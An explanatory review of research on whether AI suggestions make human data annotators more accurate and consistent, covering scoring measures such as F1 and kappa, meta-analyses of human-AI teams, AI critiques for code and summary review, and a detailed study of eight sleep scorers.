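# Does AI assistance make human annotators more accurate and consistent, and why do the gains vary?

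## How annotators work with AI suggestions and how their work is scored

Data annotation means labeling data, such as by deciding whether a sentence is true, which of two chatbot answers is better, or where in a night's recording a patient's sleep was briefly disturbed. Some annotators are specialists, such as sleep technicians, and many others take on tasks through online platforms such as Prolific. In AI-assisted annotation, the annotator sees output from an AI system before choosing the final label. The AI may provide only search results, or it may fill in the whole form for the annotator to check. The aim is better labels with less effort. The results vary a good deal between tasks and between people doing the same task, and some of that variation comes from how researchers score the work.

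### Why the labels matter

AI developers depend on annotators at several points. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models to behave as people want. Annotators judge a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they approve. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators are fast becoming the least reliable part of this process. Model outputs keep getting longer and more complex, annotators work under time pressure, and their errors pass into the trained system.

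In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online raters fact-checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, using whatever they could find on the web. Without AI assistance, they were right 75.1% of the time on average. If a developer trained a model on one such rating per sentence, about a quarter of the labels would be wrong. Safety work also depends on human labels, because developers build monitors and benchmarks from people's judgments of whether conversations or an AI agent's actions are safe.

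Errors in a test set distort the score of every model evaluated on it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers tag 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with and without suggestions from GPT-4. They then scored the same GPT-4 tags against each set of crowdworker labels. GPT-4's average F1 (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was 0.47 against labels from unaided crowdworkers and 0.79 against labels from crowdworkers who had seen its suggestions.

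### Forms of assistance

AI assistance varies in how strongly it steers annotators towards a particular answer. The weakest forms supply material without a verdict. The lightest version of Jain and colleagues' fact-checking assistant showed its search queries and the results, with links and snippets. A fuller version added a numbered list of passages that the AI had selected as relevant and quoted word for word from the web pages. The rater still had to read them and decide whether the sentence being checked was accurate.

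A suggested label goes further, since it names an answer. Schroeder and colleagues printed "Suggested tags:" and the model's list after each quote, and annotators had to enter any tags they agreed with in the form themselves. They also used a variant of the screen that identified the tags as coming from an AI. Shi and colleagues tried to reduce the suggestions' influence by giving raters as many as three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. They randomized the order and hid the model's confidence so that raters could not see which answer the model ranked first.

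In pre-annotation, AI labels the material first, and annotators then check the labels. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, gave annotators surveillance-style videos that a model had cut into segments, each with a proposed label and a flag for normal or abnormal behaviour. Annotators could accept, edit, relabel, split, merge or remove the segments. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people looked for and corrected mistakes in a series of emission tables that an AI had annotated.

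Pre-annotation can also cover only part of a task. In a second method that Shi and colleagues tested, the model splits a question into subtasks and answers each one several times. The share of matching answers serves as its confidence. The model fills in the subtasks where confidence is high and leaves the others blank for the rater. On one of their datasets, a test of cultural knowledge, the model supplied answers for 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing.

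The fullest displays add reasons and a confidence figure to the label. Jain and colleagues' most complete version broke each sentence into factual claims, explained each claim with citations, and gave a verdict on every claim and on the sentence as a whole. It also stated its confidence, for example as "low (65%)". The AI had run 50 times on the sentence, and the percentage was the share of usable runs that reached the most common verdict. Such an explanation gives the annotator something to check the label against, but also reasons to believe it.

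Annotators can see any of these displays from the start of the job or after it. In a second check, the annotator finishes alone, then sees the AI's labels and revises. This lets researchers compare the same person's work on the same data before and after the AI's help. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tried both timings with eight professional sleep scorers, who marked arousals, the brief disturbances of sleep that help doctors diagnose sleep disorders. Each scorer also used two versions of the tool. The "black box" version only suggested where an arousal began. The "white box" version also drew the model's confidence as a curve along the recording and highlighted the signals that most influenced the prediction.

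Small details of the interface can also matter, such as what happens to a suggestion the annotator ignores. Kraft and colleagues' system left a suggestion out of the final scoring unless the scorer accepted it, whereas a pre-filled form normally keeps an ignored label.

Researchers call the combination of person and tool a human-AI team. A team is usually one person working with one tool, as each scorer did in Kraft and colleagues' study. Most of Shi and colleagues' human results, however, come from committees of three raters, with the most common answer counting as the committee's. Committee scores are hard to compare with individual scores because voting alone removes some errors. When Jain and colleagues took the majority rating for each sentence, unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6%.

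### Precision, recall and F1

When each item gets one label, researchers often report accuracy, the share of items labelled correctly. Accuracy is misleading when the thing to find is rare. If 10% of messages are harmful, an annotator who flags no messages is still 90% accurate. Studies of rare events therefore use precision and recall.

Suppose a recording contains 100 true events. An annotator marks 80 places, and 60 of those marks are right. Precision is the share of the marks that are correct, 60/80 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the true events that the annotator found, 60/100 = 0.60. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

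F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. An annotator who marks only a few obvious cases will have a poor F1 despite high precision, because recall is low. Marking almost everything to find every rare event also produces a poor F1, because many of the marks are wrong and precision is low.

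Scoring the timing of events also requires a tolerance, since two people rarely mark exactly the same instant. Kraft and colleagues counted a mark as correct if it fell within a set time of the true event, a little under ten seconds in one of their comparisons. They also used the F1 scores to calculate a benefit ratio, which is the human-AI team's improvement over the unaided human divided by the AI's improvement over the unaided human.

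Annotators with very different habits can get the same F1 score. In the same study, one scorer working alone marked 48 arousals, of which 35 matched a consensus list of 76, giving a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.46. The clinic's original annotation of those recordings had 160 marks, of which 66 matched, giving a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.87. Both have an F1 score of 0.56.

### Agreement beyond chance

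Agreement is a comparison between annotators, and it needs no correct answers. The simplest version is the share of items to which two people give the same label. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, warns that this raw figure can overstate reliability, especially when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

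kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates chance agreement for kappa by multiplying, for each label, the shares of items to which the two annotators assign it, then adding the products. Suppose two annotators each mark 10% of the items and agree on 90% of all items. By chance, both would mark 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the items and both would leave 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% unmarked, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

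Kappa is low here because both annotators mark few items, which makes chance agreement high. Out of 100 items, each annotator marks ten, and only five of those marks are shared. They agree on 90 items, but 85 of those are items that neither marked. If each had marked half of the items and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

*MME-Safety* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, compared GPT-4o's labels with the majority vote of human annotators. The two matched closely on whether a response was relevant, but kappa was only 0.630 because most of the responses were relevant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats values above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. Such thresholds are rough conventions, and James notes that not all researchers accept them.

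Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, equals 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement. In the example above that is 1 − 0.10/0.18, again 0.44. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and on a rating scale it can count small disagreements less than large ones.

Kappa and F1 scores cannot be compared directly. F1 measures how closely labels match a set of correct labels, without correcting for chance, while kappa measures how closely people agree with each other and does correct for chance. *Underperformance or Pluralism* (Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi, 2025) describes a test in which models identify moral values. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.55, and the human annotators' kappa was 0.36. These two numbers do not show whether the model did better or worse than the annotators.

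### Whose labels count as correct

Precision, recall and F1 all need a reference standard, the set of labels that researchers treat as correct. This standard often comes from one expert. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), a test set about the safety of AI companions, one trained annotator read 2,123 conversations and put each into one of nine categories. Kappa between those initial labels and the machine's was 0.59. Because the initial labels came from only one person, that figure doesn't separate the machine's errors from the annotator's.

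A consensus of several annotators reduces the effect of personal habits. Schroeder and colleagues kept a tag if at least three of five people had chosen it. Kraft and colleagues grouped marks that lay close together in time, then used a statistical procedure to estimate which groups were real arousals and how reliable each annotator was. The procedure gave more weight to the more reliable annotators. It assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently, which would be less likely if they had all seen the same AI suggestions, but the consensus used only unaided scoring.

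Annotators can also score too high when the consensus they are compared with includes their own labels. Gutiérrez and colleagues compared each annotator with a consensus of six in this way, and they caution that this probably inflates the match.

The remaining common source is an answer key, which suits questions with a documented answer. Shi and colleagues accepted a dataset only if experts or a curated key supported its labels and at least 90% of the labels were accurate. An annotator who never made a mistake would still score only about 90% against a key that is 90% accurate.

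The standard used for scoring can change a result more than the choice of tool. Kraft and colleagues' AI made 210 marks on two of the recordings. Their F1 was 0.70 when scored against the clinic's own labels, for which a single expert had scored each recording, but 0.51 against the consensus. The AI had learned from the clinic's labels, so scoring against them favoured it.

### Accuracy, agreement and spread

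Reports on AI assistance often say that it makes annotators "more consistent". This can mean that annotators give the same labels to the same items more often, or that their accuracy scores are less spread out, usually as measured by the standard deviation. Either can happen without the other, and annotators can be consistent in both senses and still give wrong labels.

Two annotators might each find 60 of the 100 true events in the recording and add 20 false marks. Both would have an F1 of 0.67, so the spread would be zero, but they could have as few as 20 true events in common if one did well on the early part of the recording and the other on the late part. If both instead accepted every label an AI proposed, they would agree perfectly and the spread would again be zero, however good or bad the AI was. James makes the general point that agreement is evidence of reliability but does not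 establish validity. Oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement, and so can tight deadlines that push everyone towards the same superficial judgement.

Kraft and colleagues report both kinds of figures. Alpha for the unaided scoring was 0.11, barely better than chance. The standard deviation of the F1 scores, measured against the clinic's labels, was 0.09 when scorers worked alone and 0.05 when the same scorers used the AI. Their F1 scores were therefore closer together with the AI, but they may not have been marking the same arousals.

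For this reason, Gutiérrez and colleagues reported time spent, closeness to the consensus and agreement between pairs of annotators separately. They also separated disagreement about when an event starts and ends from disagreement about what it is. Suggestions might raise agreement simply by making annotators' start and end points more consistent. They might also raise it through anchoring, in which seeing a suggestion first shifts an annotator's judgement towards it.

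## When suggestions make the average annotator more accurate

Whether suggestions raise an annotator's accuracy depends on how often the AI is right and on what the annotator does with its right and wrong answers. For tasks with one label per item, a simple identity combines the two:

assisted accuracy = a × q1 + (1 − a) × q0

Here a is the share of items on which the AI is right, q1 is the annotator's accuracy on those items after seeing the suggestion, and q0 is the same accuracy on the items where the AI is wrong. The identity holds for every annotator and every tool, because the AI is either right or wrong on each item. Only experiments can show how large q1 and q0 are.

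### The break-even point

Suppose an annotator working alone labels 70% of items correctly. With suggestions, the annotator is right on 90% of the items where the AI is right and on 40% of those where it is wrong. If the AI is right on 80 items out of 100, the annotator labels 72 of those 80 and 8 of the other 20 correctly, so accuracy rises from 70% to 80%.

That rise of ten points combines a larger gain with a loss. If the items the AI gets right and the items it gets wrong are equally hard for the annotator, an annotator working alone would label 56 of the 80 and 14 of the 20 correctly. The suggestions therefore add 16 correct labels on the 80 and lose 6 on the 20. Those six are due to over-reliance, since the annotator would have got them right alone.

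A less accurate AI offers less to gain and more to lose. Assistance breaks even when

0.90a + 0.40(1 − a) = 0.70

which gives a = 0.60. Assistance helps this annotator only if the AI is right more than 60% of the time. In general, the break-even accuracy is (unaided accuracy − q0) / (q1 − q0). Annotators who catch more of the AI's mistakes can benefit from a worse AI. If q0 were 60% instead of 40%, the break-even point would fall to 33%.

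Beating the unaided annotator is not the same as beating the AI. For the annotator in the example, the results are:

| AI accuracy | Assisted accuracy | Compared with the annotator alone (70%) | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | −5 points | +15 points |
| 60% | 70% | 0 | +10 points |
| 70% | 75% | +5 points | +5 points |
| 80% | 80% | +10 points | 0 |
| 90% | 85% | +15 points | −5 points |

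An annotator and an AI together are more accurate than either alone (complementarity) only when the AI's accuracy is between 60% and 80%. Above 80%, a better AI keeps making the annotator more accurate, but the annotator makes the AI's labels worse. To improve on the AI, an annotator has to correct more errors than they introduce. If the AI labels 90 of 100 items correctly and the annotator wrongly changes 5% of those 90, they introduce 4.5 errors and have to correct nearly half of the AI's ten errors to make up for them.

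The table simplifies by holding q1 and q0 fixed. An annotator who has seen the AI be right nine times out of ten may well stop checking its suggestions, and then q0 falls as the AI improves.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that shows how much the annotators' side of the identity matters. The AI's accuracy (73%), the interface and the pool of participants were the same for every task. Working with the AI instead of alone raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69% when they spotted fake hotel reviews, and from 81% to 90% when they classified pictures of birds.

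The identity implies that to reach 90% accuracy on the birds, people must have been right on at least 63% of the pictures that the AI got wrong, even if they accepted every correct suggestion. On the hotel reviews, people were less accurate than the AI, so they must have overruled at least 5% of its correct suggestions. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI on it.

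### Finding what annotators miss

Many annotation jobs ask people to find things, such as names in a text or arousals in an overnight sleep recording. Annotators working alone overlook a lot, and checking a suggestion is usually easier than searching for the item. AI assistance therefore most often improves accuracy by pointing out items the annotator would have missed, which raises recall more than precision.

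The annotator in the earlier example makes 80 marks in a recording with 100 true events and gets 60 of them right. If an AI suggests 25 more marks, of which 20 are right, and the annotator accepts them all, the annotator has 80 correct marks out of 105. Recall rises from 0.60 to 0.80, but precision rises only from 0.75 to 0.76. If fewer than three quarters of the new marks had been right, precision would have fallen, while recall would still have risen.

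*Understanding Human-AI Work Collaboration using a Randomized Field Study* (Maurya, Kekre and Telang, 2019) reports an early experiment that shows this pattern in real annotation. Two groups of 15 workers tagged named entities, such as people, organisations and places, in the same 2,975 documents over three days. One group saw suggestions from a machine-learning model, and the other worked without them. A tag counted as correct only if it covered exactly the right words and gave the right entity type.

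Average recall was 0.43 in the unaided group and 0.56 in the assisted group. Precision was 0.64 and 0.71, respectively, and F1 was 0.51 and 0.63. All the differences were statistically significant, though the number of documents makes the experiment look larger than it is. Each average is based on 15 observations, the same as the number of workers in each group.

Maurya and colleagues also pooled the tags of each group and compared them with the model's own:

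| | Unaided workers | AI alone | Assisted workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recall | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Entities missed completely | 16.5% | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| F1, scored word by word | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

With assistance, the share of entities that workers tagged exactly right was 11.6 percentage points higher, and the share they missed completely was 10.3 points lower, so nearly all of the gain in recall corresponds to fewer omissions. The model missed 8.4% of the entities and the assisted workers missed only 6.2%, so the workers must have found at least a quarter of the entities the model missed, rather than just copying its tags. They also added some false tags of their own, and their output contained slightly more false tags than the model's.

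The last row of the table shows that whether the model beat unaided workers depends on how accuracy is scored. The model did better when scored on whole entities, but clearly worse when scored on individual words. One reason may be that it did better on short names, while people did better on names longer than four words. Assisted workers did best on both scores.

### Suggestions for expert coders

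The named-entity model was small by later standards. Gu, Li and colleagues tested language models in a working research project, the Global Terrorism Database, which records terrorist attacks around the world from news reports (*Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Findings of ACL, 2026). The database's staff first group the reports that describe the same attack, then record details such as the location, target, weapon type and number of people killed. Gu and colleagues compared experts working alone, AI working alone and experts who could see the AI's answers.

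AI alone did not group the reports well. Experts had sorted 500 documents into 371 events. The language-model method that came closest to their sorting reproduced 203 of those groups exactly, with a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.65. This was far better than the word-matching software the database had been using, which had a recall of 0.09.

Models also invented details. When the reports omitted a piece of information, such as the number of deaths, the right answer was "not available", but most of the eight models tested gave that answer in only about a quarter of such cases. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so in 39% of cases. All eight date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. Other errors came from unfamiliarity with the project's conventions. For example, the database's rules count an assassination carried out with explosives as an assassination, but the model tended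 to label it a bombing.

The AI was more useful as an assistant. Experts filled in nine details for each of 212 events, with suggestions from GPT-4o-mini in one condition and without them in the other. With suggestions, they worked 25% faster and agreed with one another more. They used the suggestions about 60% of the time overall, but 92% of the time for the country and only 40% for the location, partly because "location" could mean a region or a single village.

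None of this shows that the experts became more accurate. Their own labels were the standard, so there was no independent way to tell whether a change that followed a suggestion was an improvement or a mistake. For the same reason, q1 and q0 in the identity cannot be estimated from the experiment. Experts who coded without seeing suggestions gave the same answer as the model about 55% of the time, and the different groups of experts did not agree with one another significantly more often than that. The model's answers were therefore about as close to an expert's as another expert's were, which makes frequent acceptance easier to justify. The experts may still have accepted some wrong answers they would not have given alone.

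### Gains across many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it estimates the average effect better than a single experiment with one task and one tool. The standard reference is the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and were published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so they yielded 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most AI-assisted annotation.

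The review uses Hedges' g to put different measures on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If unaided annotators average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means assisted annotators average 75%. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

On the measures the researchers chose, people with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

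The results varied enormously, and Vaccaro and colleagues looked for characteristics of the experiments, called moderators, that could explain why. The main ones are:

| Experiments | Comparisons | g against people alone | g against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI better than people alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
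| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Image data | 164 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Text data | 96 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| AI explanation shown | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| No AI explanation | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |
| AI confidence shown | 101 | 0.59 | −0.12 |
| No AI confidence | 269 | 0.66 | −0.29 |

The effect of assistance depended most on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. When people were stronger, the combination outperformed either one alone. When the AI was stronger, people gained more from its help but still performed well below the AI alone. The break-even example fits this second case, where assistance from a 90% accurate AI raised the annotator's accuracy by 15 points but left it 5 points below the AI's.

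Most annotation is closer to the decision tasks, in which people chose from a set of options or gave a number, than to the creation tasks, in which they produced something open-ended such as a text. The type of task made a significant difference when people working with AI were compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. The type of data mattered both in that comparison and in the one with people working alone, and people gained about half as much from AI on text as on images. Explanations, displays of the AI's confidence, and whether the participants were crowdworkers or experts made no significant difference to either comparison.

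The gain over people alone may be overstated. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, as we would expect if researchers and journals were more likely to publish successes. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this bias when they compared people using AI with the better of the person or the AI alone. Experiments that tested the same people with and without AI also showed larger gains over people alone (0.74) than those that compared separate groups (0.52).

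The combination fell further behind the better of people or AI alone in older experiments than in newer ones. The average was −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 and 0.11 for those from 2023, although neither the 2022 nor the 2023 average differed significantly from zero. An October 2026 update by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) suggests that this trend has not continued with newer language models. The update covers only experiments with generative AI and has almost no overlap with the earlier set. In 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, the combination outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Against the better of people or AI alone, the average was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

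That second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few of the newer experiments tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers but remains significant. The outcomes also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, so the averages are only a rough guide to labelling.

People again gained more when the AI was the stronger of the two. Unlike in the earlier comparison, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, and crowdworkers gained less than other participants. Dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as leads for further experiments because they tested many moderators without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that used explanations may have differed in other ways too.

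AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for *AutoAnalysis*. An agent using a model from a different company's family then checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted results. The researchers also checked small samples themselves, but they note that two models can make the same mistakes.

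Division of labour also looked promising in the 2024 review, but only three experiments had tried it. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, a model labelled an image if its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and otherwise passed the image to a person. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Each image had only one labeller, so people had no suggestions to over-rely on.

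In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analyse the 74 original papers and offer another explanation for why people working with AI compared poorly with the better of the person or the AI alone. They argue that most participants never had a chance to learn when the AI was reliable. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 items with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions that told people the correct answer after each item. Where participants saw AI explanations without this feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). Where they had both, it tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero.

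Feedback could plausibly raise both q1 and q0, because it lets people learn which suggestions to distrust. But the evidence is limited, since only 24 comparisons combined feedback with explanations. No study had randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

### AI critiques for people who judge model outputs

People who rate a model's answers face a version of the search problem, since they have to notice what is wrong with a summary or a piece of code. An AI can write a critique that points to possible flaws, rather than suggest a rating. In an early test of this idea at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) trained models to criticise summaries and showed the critiques to people whose job was to list flaws. With this help, people listed about 50% more flaws.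 They also found flaws that human writers had planted in some summaries to mislead readers 50% more often.

Most of the flaws that assisted people listed came directly from the AI. They took about as many from it as unaided people found in total, so they must have contributed fewer of their own than they would have alone. Recall still improved, but people may be less likely to find a flaw that the AI misses, and a count of all the flaws would not show this.

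*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied code instead of summaries. A model called CriticGPT reviewed code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the same code, either alone or starting from CriticGPT's pre-filled comments. They spent around 50 minutes on a typical example. Much of the code contained subtle bugs planted by other contractors, who had chosen bugs that an AI critic missed at least some of the time.

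CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone. CriticGPT also described bugs that did not exist, but the contractors often removed its comments, so their final reviews had fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. The assisted contractors caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone. McAleese and colleagues warn that an invented bug could mislead a reviewer into a mistake they would not have made alone.

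Better critiques do not guarantee better ratings, because a rater still has to decide how much each flaw matters. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small test in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and then rated the paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored the new ratings, which are much closer together, but four people and one paper cannot establish that, and nobody knows which ratings were more accurate. The experiments by Jain and colleagues are a better test of whether assistance improves raters' judgments, because they use fact-checking, which has documented answers to score against.

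### Labelling time

Saving time is often the main reason for giving annotators suggestions, but the results are mixed. Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026) measured a clear saving in *AnnoABSA*. Eight students with experience of the task marked opinions in restaurant reviews. For each opinion, they selected what it was about and the words that expressed it, then chose a category and labelled the opinion positive, negative or neutral. Each student did 50 examples with suggestions from a language model and 50 without, on separate days and in an order that varied between students.

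The average time per example fell 30.5%, from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. The annotators' speeds also became more alike, with the standard deviation dropping from 6.9 to 3.5 seconds. Hellwig and colleagues did not measure whether the labels were as good, so the annotators could have saved some of that time by checking less carefully.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara also predicted that suggestions would save time, but they found no sign that anyone worked faster. Crowdworkers tagging the New York quotes took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions. With GPT-4's suggestions printed below the quote they took 78 seconds, and with Llama's they took 91. Some of the extra time may have gone to a question assisted workers had to answer about how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted workers felt more confident about their answers, but they failed simple checks of their understanding about as often as unaided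 workers.

These results probably differ because annotators spent their time on different things in the two tasks. Marking four linked pieces of information takes many clicks, and a correct suggestion saves most of them. In the tagging task, people still had to read and interpret the quote and enter the tags themselves, and they had to read the suggestions as well. When Schroeder and colleagues highlighted the suggested tags on the form instead, the time fell to 66 seconds, which was still longer than without suggestions.

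Time per item also understates the benefit when suggestions improve the labels. Maurya and colleagues' workers were only 8% faster per document with assistance, taking 4.7 minutes instead of 5.2. But they tagged more entities in each document and got more of them right, so correct entities per hour rose 32%, from 40 to 53.

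## Eight sleep scorers: how much of the AI's advantage each one captured

The sleep study by Kraft and colleagues gives results for each of its eight scorers, with and without the AI, so it shows individual differences that an average gain can hide. With the AI, all eight moved closer to the labels of the clinic whose data had trained it, some by a little and some by a lot. But they did not improve on average when measured against a consensus of the scorers.

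### How the study worked

A sleep clinic records a patient's brain activity, breathing, heartbeat and muscle activity overnight. A scorer then reads the recording and marks the start of each arousal. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine defines an arousal as an abrupt change in brain-wave frequency that lasts at least three seconds and follows at least ten seconds of stable sleep.

Experts often disagree about which changes qualify. *Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers* (Pitkänen, Huttunen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten experts from seven sleep centres who had scored the same 50 nights. When one expert's marks were scored against another's, the median F1 was 0.57. An AI trained on other recordings reached 0.61 against the same experts.

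The eight participants in Kraft and colleagues' study all had at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics, and more than half had over ten. Many other experts declined to take part, mainly because they feared AI would replace them or did not want to give away their expertise. Those who agreed may therefore have been more open to AI than most scorers.

The participants worked remotely while a moderator watched their screens. After training on one recording, they scored four more in random order. They scored each recording only up to 1 a.m., which left about three hours of sleep per patient. On two of the four, they first marked the arousals without assistance, then went through the recording again with the AI's suggestions and could add or delete marks. On the other two, they saw the suggestions from the start, so only the first two allow a comparison of the same person with and without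 assistance.

The AI was a neural network trained on the clinic's labels, which about five professionals at a hospital in Esslingen, Germany, had made as part of their normal work. Its training data did not include the recordings in the study. Its developers had set it to miss as few arousals as possible, even though this produced more false alarms.

### Results against the clinic's labels

The clinic's labels for the two recordings contain 160 arousals. The averages against them were:

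| | Scorers alone | Scorers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct marks | 58 | 88 | 130 |
| False marks | 50 | 66 | 80 |
| Missed arousals | 102 | 72 | 30 |
| Precision | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| F1 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

As in the named-entity experiment, most of the improvement came from finding items that people had missed, though precision also rose a little. All eight scorers did better with the AI than alone, but none did as well as the AI by itself.

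The average gain in F1 was 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.075 to 0.20 and a p-value of 0.012. The p-value comes from a test that flips the signs of the eight gains in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Eight people allow only 256 combinations, and all eight gained, so 0.012 is about as low as the p-value can go in a study of this size. It is good evidence that assistance moved people towards the clinic's labels, but it doesn't measure how far they moved.

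Kraft and colleagues interpret the gain as a sign that the scorers began to score more like the people who labelled the training data. Whether the scorers also became better at recognising arousals depends on how good those labels are.

### Results against the scorers' consensus

The consensus includes the clinic as a ninth annotator alongside the eight scorers and contains 76 arousals, fewer than half as many as the clinic marked. Against this consensus, the scorers' average F1 was 0.57 both with and without assistance (difference 0.003, confidence interval −0.030 to 0.037). The AI alone scored 0.51, which was not significantly different from the scorers' average in either condition.

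Recall still rose, from 0.67 to 0.84 on average across the eight participants, but precision fell from 0.52 to 0.44. The scorers added many marks and deleted very few. Half of them deleted nothing when the AI explained its suggestions, and only one deleted anything when it gave no explanations.

The published counts show how the same marks could produce a clear gain against the clinic's labels and none against the consensus. The eight scorers made 858 marks alone and had 1,232 after the second check, a net increase of 374. The number of correct marks rose by 239 when judged by the clinic's labels, equal to 64% of the net increase, but by only 101, or 27%, when judged by the consensus.

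F1 is twice the number of correct marks divided by the total number of marks and true events. Each new mark adds 1 to the denominator and, if correct, 2 to the numerator. New marks therefore raise F1 only if the share that is correct exceeds half the current F1. Against the clinic's labels, the scorers started at 0.42, so 21% of their new marks had to be correct, and 64% were. Against the consensus, they started at 0.57 and needed about 28%, but 27% were correct, so F1 hardly changed.

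Scorer 1, an extreme case, ended the second check with 31 more marks than before. The number of marks matching the clinic's labels rose by 22, while the number matching the consensus rose by 2. F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.59 against the clinic's labels but fell from 0.70 to 0.61 against the consensus.

Kraft and colleagues conclude that, judged by the consensus, the scorers could not reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from its wrong ones. The selection was also hard because most of the suggestions that were new to a scorer were wrong. Of the AI's 210 marks, 73 matched the consensus and 137 did not. The average scorer had already found 51 of the 76 consensus arousals alone, so at most 25 of the correct suggestions were new to that person. Even if every false mark the scorer had made coincided with one of the AI's, about 80 wrong suggestions would remain. An expert who accepted suggestions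 at random would therefore have added at least three wrong marks for every correct one.

Neither standard can establish which marks are right. The clinic's labels match the consensus no better than the average participant's marks do, and the consensus includes the participants' own unaided marks, which inflates their unaided scores. The consensus also leaves out any arousal that nearly everyone overlooked. If the AI pointed out a real arousal that only one person had marked at first, and others accepted the suggestion, their marks were counted as false. This is a serious weakness because the AI helps mainly by pointing out what people miss.

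The consensus also combined the marks of scorers with very different habits. Scorers 2, 4 and 8 marked few arousals, while scorers 3 and 7 marked many, as the clinic did. Only seven of the 36 pairs among the nine annotators had a kappa above 0.20. Much of this disagreement may be about how clear a change has to be to count as an arousal.

Overall agreement was very low (alpha 0.11) partly because Kraft and colleagues calculated it only over places where at least two annotators had made a mark, which leaves out the long stretches that everybody left blank. Pitkänen and colleagues compared their experts second by second through the whole night, including blank stretches, and found a median kappa of 0.46.

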